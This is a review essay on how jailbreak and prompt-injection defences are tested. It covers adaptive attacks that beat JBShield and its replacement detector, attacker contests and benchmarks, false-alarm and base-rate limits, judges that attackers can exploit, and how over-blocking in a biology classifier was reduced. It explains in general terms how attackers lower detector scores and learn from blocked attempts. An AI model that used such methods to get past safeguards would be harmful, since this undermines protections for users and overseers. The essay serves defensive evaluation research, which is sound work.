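JBShield is closer to a probe than to a separate classifier. It reads a model's activations and computes two scores, s_t for harmful content and s_j for signs of a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if

s_t ≥ T_t and s_j ≥ T_j,

where T_t and T_j are thresholds. An attacker therefore needs to lower only one of the scores.

*JBShield* (2025) reports tests with nine attacks on five open-weight models. The detector was right 95% of the time on average, and a companion component that adjusts the model's activations lowered the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. For five of the nine attacks, the developers generated new prompts against the defended models instead of using stored ones. They also reported a 0% success rate for an attack that targeted the two scores, but Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found neither a detailed description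 nor published code for that test.

Derya and Sunar built their own white-box attack, with up to 600 steps for each of 100 HarmBench requests. They report success rates of up to 53.4% against the detector and 30.7% against the full defence in the same setting. These rates count only the 88 requests for which the search produced a candidate. Out of all 100 requests, the attack beat the detector on 47. An earlier version, which targeted the detector but not the model's tendency to refuse, succeeded on 50% of 94 candidates, which is also 47 requests. The final attack therefore beat the detector on no more requests than the simpler one, but either result shows that JBShield's 0% was far too low.

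They then built a replacement that reads 15 values from three layers of the model and five positions in the prompt. It learns the usual pattern of these values for harmless prompts and for plainly harmful ones, and leaves the plainly harmful prompts to the model's own refusals. If d₊(x) and d₋(x) are a prompt's distances from the two patterns, allowing for their normal variation, the detector flags the prompt when

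min(d₊(x), d₋(x)) > T.

A jailbreak should stand out because it resembles neither pattern. At a threshold meant to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, the new detector caught all 164 prompts from the attacks on JBShield. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 81%. Those prompts were built for a different defence, so this was a fixed test. Derya and Sunar then attacked the new detector with full knowledge of it. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They argue that changes that stop the model from refusing also make the prompt look unusual, so the attacker's two goals now conflict.

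The explanation is plausible, but 7% is probably too low. The new detector missed 28% of the prompts from one standard attack program and 42% of those from another. In the original JBShield tests, the first program succeeded 62% of the time on the same model without a defence. If the missed prompts worked that often, the program would succeed on about 0.28 × 0.62, or 17%, of requests, and an attacker who knew the defence could choose that program. The detector has also been tested on only one small model, and only its own developers have tested it with adaptive attacks.

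### People, search programs and learning from failure

Nasr and colleagues' contest covered only prompt injection. It had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and participants beat every challenge. In 29 cases that both the participants and the automated search had tried, at least one person succeeded in each case, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

That comparison favours the crowd, because up to a few hundred people tried each case independently, while the search had only one run of 800 queries. Three people tried all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that is several generations old by late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

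The contest's results also look very different depending on whether success is counted by challenge or by submission. The participants as a group beat every challenge, yet against some combinations of model and defence, the share of successful submissions rounds to 0.0%. Rates by submission are a poor way to compare defences, because people of very different skill chose how often to submit and where to spend their effort. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that Spotlighting helped attackers.

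Algorithms easily beat people at attacking image classifiers because they can follow the gradient. With text, gradients are an unreliable guide, and a search that uses only whether each attempt succeeded is close to random guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore used another language model to score failed attempts from 1 to 10, but one of their attackers learned to get high scores without defeating the defence. A person can often tell from a reply why an attempt failed, and can try an idea that a search guided by scores would not have reached.

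*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) measures how much an automated attacker gains by learning from a defender's replies. The benchmark set three AI models against one another in 21 scenarios, with 945 contests in all. The attacker tried, for example, to make the defender reveal a secret or approve something it should have rejected. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered them all, while the defender began each round with no memory of earlier ones.

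| Defender | Success in round one | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Fifteen rounds also give the attacker 15 chances, so repeated attempts alone might explain the rise. To check, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in three scenarios, with the same limit of 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history succeeded in none. In these scenarios, the attackers needed to adapt to succeed. The overall success rates were still rising at round 15, so a more patient attacker could succeed more often.

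They also replayed successful attacks word for word. A replay worked 67% of the time against the same defender, but only 12% of the time against a different one. A company that tests its model with attacks developed against another company's model can therefore expect most of them to fail, even if its own model is no harder to attack. How often replays worked also depended heavily on the pair of models. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

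The crowd's advantage over a single search may come partly from variety. In the benchmark, three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs against each defender as the best one alone, although they also had three times as many contests. The benchmark covers agents' security rather than harmful requests, and most of its comparisons rest on five contests per scenario and pair of models. Jain and colleagues note that attacker models sometimes refuse to attack, which gives human testers another advantage.

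### Is this the same problem as with images?

Nasr and colleagues treat jailbreaks as the problem already familiar from image classifiers. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the language-model version is harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may bring no real progress. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both papers. Language-model researchers can borrow the testing rules from the work on images, but they lack its precise limits on the attacker and its strong attack that takes little compute.

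Limits on what an attacker may type are hard to set because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt. In image classification, by contrast, changing a picture too much can change its correct label. Companies also update hosted models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that jailbreaks ought to be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model only has to withhold certain information in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Another is that newer models are visibly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of average attacks, but see little improvement against the strongest ones. A third is that companies might reduce the risk enough by combining many safeguards and keeping the details private. Rando and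 colleagues agree that this protects users, but worry that it prevents outsiders from testing the systems rigorously.

They propose separating two kinds of research. Work on real security can demonstrate harmful failures without defining harm exactly. Work aimed at scientific understanding should use narrower problems with clear rules, such as allowing the attacker to add only a prefix of fixed length. Gilmer and colleagues had criticized image researchers for studying this kind of artificial problem. Both positions are reasonable as long as nobody mistakes success on the narrow problem for security against real attackers.

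The lack of definitions weakens the re-tests less than it weakens the claims they overturned. The 100% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers would still be damning if a stricter judge rejected a tenth of the answers. A low success rate is much harder to interpret. The 7% against the rebuilt JBShield depends on the judge, the 600-step limit and the skill of two researchers, and a 7% rate against another defence could come from a much weaker attack.

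## False alarms, rare attacks and changing traffic

A detector can fail even if attackers don't adapt to it. Attacks are usually rare, and real traffic seldom looks like the test data, so a detector with good test results may still produce mostly false alarms or miss most instances of a well-known attack.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its harm classifier has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. It catches 90 of the harmful requests, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are right. Researchers call this share the precision. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, then

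precision = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR].

Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 47%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to a hypothetical small computer network that each day produced a million log records and suffered two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. If a detector caught 70% of intrusions and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, 58% of its alarms would be right. If it raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be right, even if it caught every intrusion. Several of the detectors whose results Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although the best came close to the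 rate needed.

Axelsson had no data on how security staff respond to false alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022) complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still did not clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

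How much precision matters depends on what happens to flagged requests. If an analyst has to investigate each one, 9,999 false alarms could make the classifier useless. If the software sends them to a weaker model instead, nobody has to read them, but 1% of harmless requests get a worse answer.

### Why good test results did not carry over

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators rarely used learned intrusion detectors despite so much research on them. They argued that finding attacks is harder than most tasks at which machine learning succeeds. A bad product recommendation costs a shop little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Ordinary network traffic also varies so much that unusual activity is often harmless, and an alarm that only reports something unusual doesn't help the operator decide what to do. Researchers also had few realistic public datasets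 for testing their detectors.

Test data can also make a detector look much better than it is. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured this with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They re-tested Drebin and a second detector, MaMaDroid, using the F1 score, which combines precision P with the true-positive rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Researchers often test a detector by shuffling all their files and holding out a different part in each round. When Pendlebury and colleagues did this with two malware detectors, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and shuffling puts members of most families into the training data, but a detector in use faces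 families that didn't exist when its developers trained it.

The share of malware in the test matters just as much. With 90% malware in both the training and the test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even when the training apps were older than the test apps. But a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that test, since its precision would be 0.9 and its true-positive rate 1. MaMaDroid's developers had reported a score of up to 0.99 on data with 86% malware. That made it look like the best of the three detectors Pendlebury and colleagues compared, but it came last under realistic conditions.

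In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues looked for ten such pitfalls in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly misrepresented the real problem, and 73% used information in training that wouldn't have been available in practice. More than half had an inadequate threat model. The researchers chose representative papers instead of a random sample, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field. Only 10% of the papers ignored the base rate, but 77% of the authors who answered the researchers' survey thought this mistake was common.

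They also showed how much one of these pitfalls can matter. When the benign apps came from Google's app store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, Drebin caught 96.4% of the malware. When both came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%. The address play.google.com had been one of the five strongest signs of a benign app, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. Because ten out of eleven apps were benign, overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, and a researcher who reported only accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

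Tests of detectors for AI agents repeat some of these mistakes. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of prompt injection or other abnormal behaviour in an agent's records. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers then trained their own detectors. If attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, one of them would have raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. With the same error rates, its precision would have been about 80% in a test where half of the sessions were hijacked.

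### Jailbreaks and requests change

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Weekly retraining mostly solved the problem, even without new human labels. The detector labelled each week's requests itself and was then retrained on those labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. The method works only while jailbreaks change gradually, because a detector that mislabels an entirely new kind will be retrained on the wrong labels. To catch new kinds, the researchers built a second system that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches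 it to other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. This system missed more jailbreaks overall but caught some that the first had missed.

A miss rate of 5.5% is small compared with the rates in Nasr and colleagues' re-tests, where adaptive attacks often succeeded more than 90% of the time. But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. They also reconstructed part of the timeline from votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks, so their figures may not match what a company would see. Retraining has been less dependable with malware. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android study, found that detectors may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

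Moving a detector to a new setting can reduce its performance more than the passage of time does. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one collection of agent records and tested them on another, which came from different agents using mostly different tools. None of the detectors ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones more often than chance. One type had been nearly perfect when trained and tested on the second collection. Within each collection, a detector could rely on superficial cues such as the fixed wording of the attacks.

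### A good ranking with almost no detections

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether jailbreak detectors stay within their false-positive limits on real users' prompts. The study ran five detectors on four language models, using twelve families of published jailbreaks. Four of the detectors, including a linear probe, read a model's internal activity. The fifth is text-based and flags text that a model predicts poorly.

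The researchers set each detector's threshold τ so that a share α of a set of harmless prompts would score above it. They used α = 5% and 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on real users' harmless prompts. For MTK, the detector they studied most closely, the rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four models. On a second collection of real prompts, it exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. MTK gave the curated prompts lower scores than the real ones, so its threshold was too low for real traffic. The small number of curated prompts doesn't explain the excess false alarms, because MTK had fewer of them when its threshold was set on an equally small set of real prompts.

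Setting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detector then missed more jailbreaks. With Llama 2, it caught an average of 57.0% across the twelve families, down from 96.5%.

Developers often hide this trade-off by reporting a single number, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

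A detector can have a large area under the ROC curve and still catch no attacks at the threshold a company needs. Suppose there are 100 harmless prompts, and every attack scores just below the eighth-highest of them. Each attack then outranks 92 of the 100, so the area is 0.92. To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, the company must set the threshold between the fifth- and sixth-highest harmless prompts. Every attack scores below that threshold, so the detector catches none. If the company accepted a rate of 8%, the detector would catch them all.

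Tehabsim and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in real data. One of their families, SAA, consists of stored prompts from the adaptive attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues. With Llama 3, MTK's area for SAA was 0.918, but it caught only 0.2% of the prompts. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

The table gives results for Llama 3. The first three columns of figures are averages over the twelve families. The percentages are the shares of jailbreak prompts caught at thresholds meant to flag 5% or 1% of real users' harmless prompts.

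| Detector | Area | Caught at 5% | Caught at 1% | SAA caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% | 0.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Unpredictable text | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% | 100% |

The probe's 41.6% was the highest average of any internal detector at the 1% setting on any of the four models. The text-based detector ranked prompts little better than chance overall, but it caught every SAA prompt, so it could still be a useful second check.

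Adjusting MTK to detect one attack family could make it worse at detecting others. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious ones with prompts resembling SAA. With Llama 3, this raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100% but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, it lowered that average from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't improve detection of SAA. MTK's published configuration was also unusually favourable. Among about 50 random settings, it had the highest average area for three of the models and the second highest for the fourth.

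All four models were small and several years old, the attacks were fixed, and the researchers had adapted some of the detectors themselves. So the percentages are a poor guide to what a company's current classifier would catch. They are shares of all attack prompts, whether or not a model would have given a harmful answer, which the study's automatic judges could not reliably determine. But the problem with the area under the curve is mathematical, so it can affect any detector that has to keep false alarms rare.

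### The price of false alarms in use

Companies that run chatbots aim for very low false-alarm rates. Cunningham and colleagues report testing the two-stage system described earlier on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. Per million requests, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals.

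Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the refusal rate is not a false-positive rate. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. If 100 of those million requests were harmful and the system refused 90 of them, the other 410 refusals would be mistakes. The actual number of harmful requests is unknown, so the 0.05% figure is not enough to calculate either the precision or the true-positive rate.

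Mistaken refusals also affect some users more than others. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that filters still react to words such as "bomb" in historical or medical questions, even though the filters are large models that do more than match keywords. It argues that once a filter catches most existing attacks, developers should concentrate on reducing false positives. That makes sense for known attacks, but a high detection rate on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how well the filter would detect attacks adapted to evade it.

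Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. To reduce false positives, it then rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In August 2026 it announced that biology-related "fallbacks", in which a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead, had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 now answers questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology much more often. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their work.

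The fallback makes mistakes less disruptive because the user still gets an answer, but mistakes still cause problems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task and that the over-blocking had become a running joke.

If all the requests that Anthropic stopped blocking were harmless, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks had been false alarms. The company didn't publish the share of all biology questions that it had blocked, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate from the change. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, meaning work with both beneficial and dangerous applications. Its announcement doesn't include figures comparing the old and new versions against an adaptive attacker.

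### How the false-alarm limit helps an attacker

An attacker doesn't have to make a harmful request look typical. It only has to score below the threshold, and the company sets the threshold high enough to let through nearly all ordinary traffic. In the notation used earlier, the attack on a request x gets past the classifier if

the smallest value of s(x′) for any x′ in A(x) is less than τ.

A stricter limit on false alarms raises τ, so the failure rate against the strongest attacker, F_worst, can only stay the same or increase.

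Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100. A threshold of 40 would flag 5% of harmless requests, and a threshold of 80 would flag 0.1%. If a plainly worded harmful request scores 90, an attacker has to lower its score by more than 50 points to pass the first threshold but by only a little over 10 to pass the second. A test using only plainly worded requests that score about 90 would show 100% detection at both thresholds, so it would give the company no reason to keep the lower one, which flags fifty times as many harmless requests.

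An attacker can also imitate the harmless requests that score highest. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Its classifier deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless, so an attacker has to disguise a request more thoroughly to get past it. Moving the boundary closer to the harmful requests reduces this protection unless the classifier also gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic believes the August version is better at this. To check, a tester could give the same adaptive attackers the same budget against both versions and measure each version's false-positive rate on the same real traffic.

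Accepting more false alarms doesn't always buy much protection, however, as Fogla and colleagues found with their disguised attacks on the intrusion detector PAYL.

A company may also have to accept more false alarms if attackers can see its safeguard. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, Anthropic at first hid a safeguard that affected some machine-learning work. The company explained that "invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly" and so produce very few false alarms. After users objected, it made the safeguard visible and accepted more false alarms, because attackers can get around a visible safeguard more easily.

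False alarms also limit how readily a company can ban accounts. If each harmless request has a 1% chance of triggering a flag, independently of the others, a user who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one flag. Even at 0.05%, the chance is about 5%, and it would be much higher for a toxicologist whose questions all resemble the ones the classifier is meant to flag. A company therefore can't reasonably ban people after a single flag. If it waits for three, an attacker can learn from two blocked attempts on each account before losing it.

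## What counts as a successful attack

A successful attack must get past the detector and still do what the attacker wants. A malicious file that scores below the detection threshold is useless to its author if it crashes, as is a chatbot's answer that complies with the request but explains nothing. Testers can usually run a file to see whether it still works, but they have to use judgement to decide whether an answer is useful.

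### Malware has to keep working

Many of the attacks on malware detectors described earlier changed a list of features rather than a program. Such an attack starts with the features x of a malicious file and calculates a change, δ, that brings the detector's score below the threshold. But the detector derives x from a file, and an attacker generally can't reverse that step to turn x + δ into a file. There may be no working program with exactly those features.

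Suppose an Android app scores 7, and the detector flags anything that scores 6 or more. A map screen has a weight of −2, so adding it to the app's feature list lowers the score to 5. In a real app, however, a map screen needs permission to use the internet, which has a weight of +1.5. The working app therefore scores 6.5, and the detector still flags it.

Pierazzi and colleagues, who transplanted benign code into Android malware to get it past Drebin, call such unintended changes side-effect features. If η stands for them, the real program has the features

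x + δ + η.

The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, and it may raise or lower the score. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack with a real program requires a successful change to the feature list, but that such a change isn't enough by itself. They named four constraints that researchers should state when they design an attack:

- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can add, remove or edit.
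- **Preserved behaviour:** what the altered program must still do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers choose a set of tests that both must pass.
- **Plausibility:** whether the program looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the changes survive clean-up steps that don't use machine learning, such as deleting code that never runs.

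Earlier attacks often failed to meet at least one of these criteria. Grosse and colleagues' altered apps would still have worked, but a simple check for unused permissions could have removed the changes. Another Android attack may have changed what the apps did, which might explain why so many of them failed.

Running the file settles most, but not all, doubts about its behaviour. Xu and colleagues' sandbox checked for malicious network activity, so it could have passed a file that contacted the attacker's server and then failed at a later step. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started each altered app on a simulated phone, but they couldn't test everything it might do. For the rest, they relied on the attack's design, which only added code and ensured that the new code never ran. These tests are incomplete, but other researchers can repeat them and should get the same result.

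The same four constraints apply to jailbreaks, but preserved behaviour becomes much harder to check.

| Constraint | Malware | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Edits that leave a valid program | Almost any wording, in one message or several |
| Preserved behaviour | The file still does its damage | The answer still gives the help that the attacker wanted |
| Plausibility | An analyst would take the file for a real program | Matters mainly if staff read the conversation |
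| Preprocessing | The changes survive the removal of unused code | The prompt survives any filtering or rewording before the model reads it |

Testers can't check instructions for making a weapon by running them as a program, and nobody can safely follow them to see whether they work. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because testers can run malicious code against a practice system.

### Scoring an answer

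The simplest judge searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed how misleading this can be. Yong and colleagues had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that translated requests into another language. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and the answers to a request about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on.

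Their alternative, StrongREJECT, combines 313 harmful requests with a judge model that scores the answers. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer was. With both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does an incoherent answer with the lowest rating on both counts. However, a convincing answer with no specific content would still score 0.5, and an answer can convince the judge without being correct.

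To compare judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers from four models. The table shows how far some judges' scores differed from the human ratings on the scale from 0 to 1. A positive bias means the judge overstated success.

| Judge | Average bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 rating of harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.26 |
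| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench's judge | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.08 |

The moderation filter's average error across all answers is moderate only because people rated most of them harmless. On answers that people rated at least partly harmful, its average error was 0.76.

Agreement with human raters has limited value if the raters can't tell whether an answer would work, and most people lack the expertise to judge a weapon design. Tehabsim and colleagues, whose study of jailbreak detectors appears in the previous section, checked 40 answers that HarmBench's judge had marked as harmful and found that only three met a stricter test of actionable harm, which they don't define. The models were also small and old. If the 40 answers were a random sample, the true share of marked answers that meet the stricter test could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%.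 Even at 20%, four out of five recorded successes would have given an attacker little real help.

### Attacks that exploit the judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges under attack conditions, using 6,642 human-labelled answers from four open-weight models to 100 HarmBench requests. When half of the answers in each comparison were harmful, the judges did little better than guessing. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

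HarmBench's judge was one of the four, and it had done well in Souly and colleagues' comparison. The choice of answers probably explains much of the difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognize. The near-chance result therefore applies to difficult answers, not all answers. The human labels were also lenient in one respect. They measured whether the model complied, not whether its answer was accurate, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful.

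An attack can benefit from a judge's mistakes even if nobody intends it to. One common attack samples many answers to each request, up to 10,000 in these experiments, and succeeds if the judge marks any of them as harmful. Even a judge that is seldom wrong may well mislabel at least one of thousands of harmless answers. On one small model, this attack had the highest reported success rate of those compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that were right. They recommend collecting several "harmful" verdicts for each request instead of stopping at the first.

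Other attacks use the judge's verdict as the goal of their search. As these attacks get better at their goal, their answers should become more harmful, but the human ratings stayed roughly flat. This may be partly because the labelled answers had all passed one judge already. Nasr and colleagues point out that judges are themselves machine-learning models, so an attack can fool a judge in the same way as it fools a safeguard. The search that evaded the PDF detectors was less likely to count harmless files as successes, because its sandbox rejected files that no longer showed malicious activity.

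### Do jailbreaks make models less competent?

Jailbroken answers may be poor because the jailbreak itself makes the task harder. To measure this effect separately from refusals, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to a model that no longer had trained refusals, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to reduce answer quality the most.

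Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss without needing a judge's opinion. They took maths and biology questions with known answers, made models refuse them, and then used eight jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. The "jailbreak tax" is

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before,

where "before" means the original model, and "after" counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

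The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model originally got 94% of school maths problems right. Under an attack in which another model kept rewriting the prompt, it lost 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8%. It lost no accuracy when the attack only added an instruction that cancelled the refusal, so the training or instructions that made it refuse hadn't damaged its ability. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, did no better overall than the smaller ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% on maths problems reworded to sound harmful.

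In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about newer models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on the company's models with five sets of biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the jailbroken figures averaged over all 28 jailbreaks.

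| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Biology knowledge relevant to weapons | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Practical virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Cloning procedures | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

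Most of Opus 4.6's average loss comes from the cloning questions. Without them it would be about 3.5%.

The difference between the studies comes from the attacks as well as the models. Nikolić and colleagues' largest losses came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt. Rewriting can damage the question, and a more capable model can't recover information the prompt no longer contains. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that kept the question intact or encoded it. Nineteen of their 28 jailbreaks used a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could decode some that Haiku 4.5 could not, which helps explain why stronger models lost less.

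Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer, as a determined attacker might, and reported the best result. Their questions were all multiple-choice, which limits how far scores can fall. A model that knew nothing would still get about 25% on a four-option test by guessing, whereas a model that can't do a maths problem will usually score zero on it.

The newer study also found that jailbreaks can reduce competence. In a preliminary test with 30 longer biology tasks, in which the model used tools and delegated work, nine jailbreaks reduced the score by an average of 40%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to about 76%. Some of the loss may reflect the researchers' difficulty in adapting the jailbreaks, since the model often stopped using the cipher partway through. Both studies also used harmless questions in place of harmful ones. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that companies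 give researchers access to versions of their models that don't refuse requests, to measure the loss on harmful tasks directly.

Although their averages differed, both studies found jailbreaks that barely reduced the model's performance. An attacker can choose which jailbreak to use, so the average loss across 28 jailbreaks matters less than the loss from those that get past the safeguards. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on the benchmark questions by only 2%. The researchers conclude that companies shouldn't count on jailbreaks making their models less useful, which seems right for short questions but is uncertain for long projects.

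### Errors in both directions

A judge can overstate the success of a weak attack and understate that of a strong one. Suppose it accepts a share α of the failed attacks and rejects a share β of the successful ones. If the true success rate is t, the measured rate will be

(1 − β)t + α(1 − t).

*ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks spread over long conversations, estimates α at about 0.12 and β at about 0.15 from 300 labelled conversations. With those values, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed 12% of the time, and one that worked 90% of the time would appear to succeed 78% of the time. The two errors cancel when the true success rate is about 44%. *ATTCK-R* gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, but by this formula the error is that small only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%.

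The more acceptable kind of error depends on what the tester wants to show. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes choosing a judge by comparing candidates' verdicts on 100 prompts and answers with the majority view of three experts. The chosen judge had the lowest false-positive rate, although this might reduce the measured success of every attack. That choice is cautious for researchers who claim that their attack works, but incautious for a company that claims its safeguard holds, because every success the judge misses makes the safeguard look stronger.

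A more accurate judge also can't make up for a weak attack. Suppose a tester records successes on 20 of 100 requests, and a careful check confirms only 10. If a better attacker could succeed on 60, the corrected figure of 10% describes the first attack more accurately but is further from F_worst, the failure rate against the strongest attacker. Most of the 37 jailbreaks in Souly and colleagues' tests scored low, but picking the best one for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99 on all three models. Some of those top scores are the judge's mistakes, so the true averages are probably lower. Even so, testing with one typical jailbreak would have greatly understated what an attacker could get.

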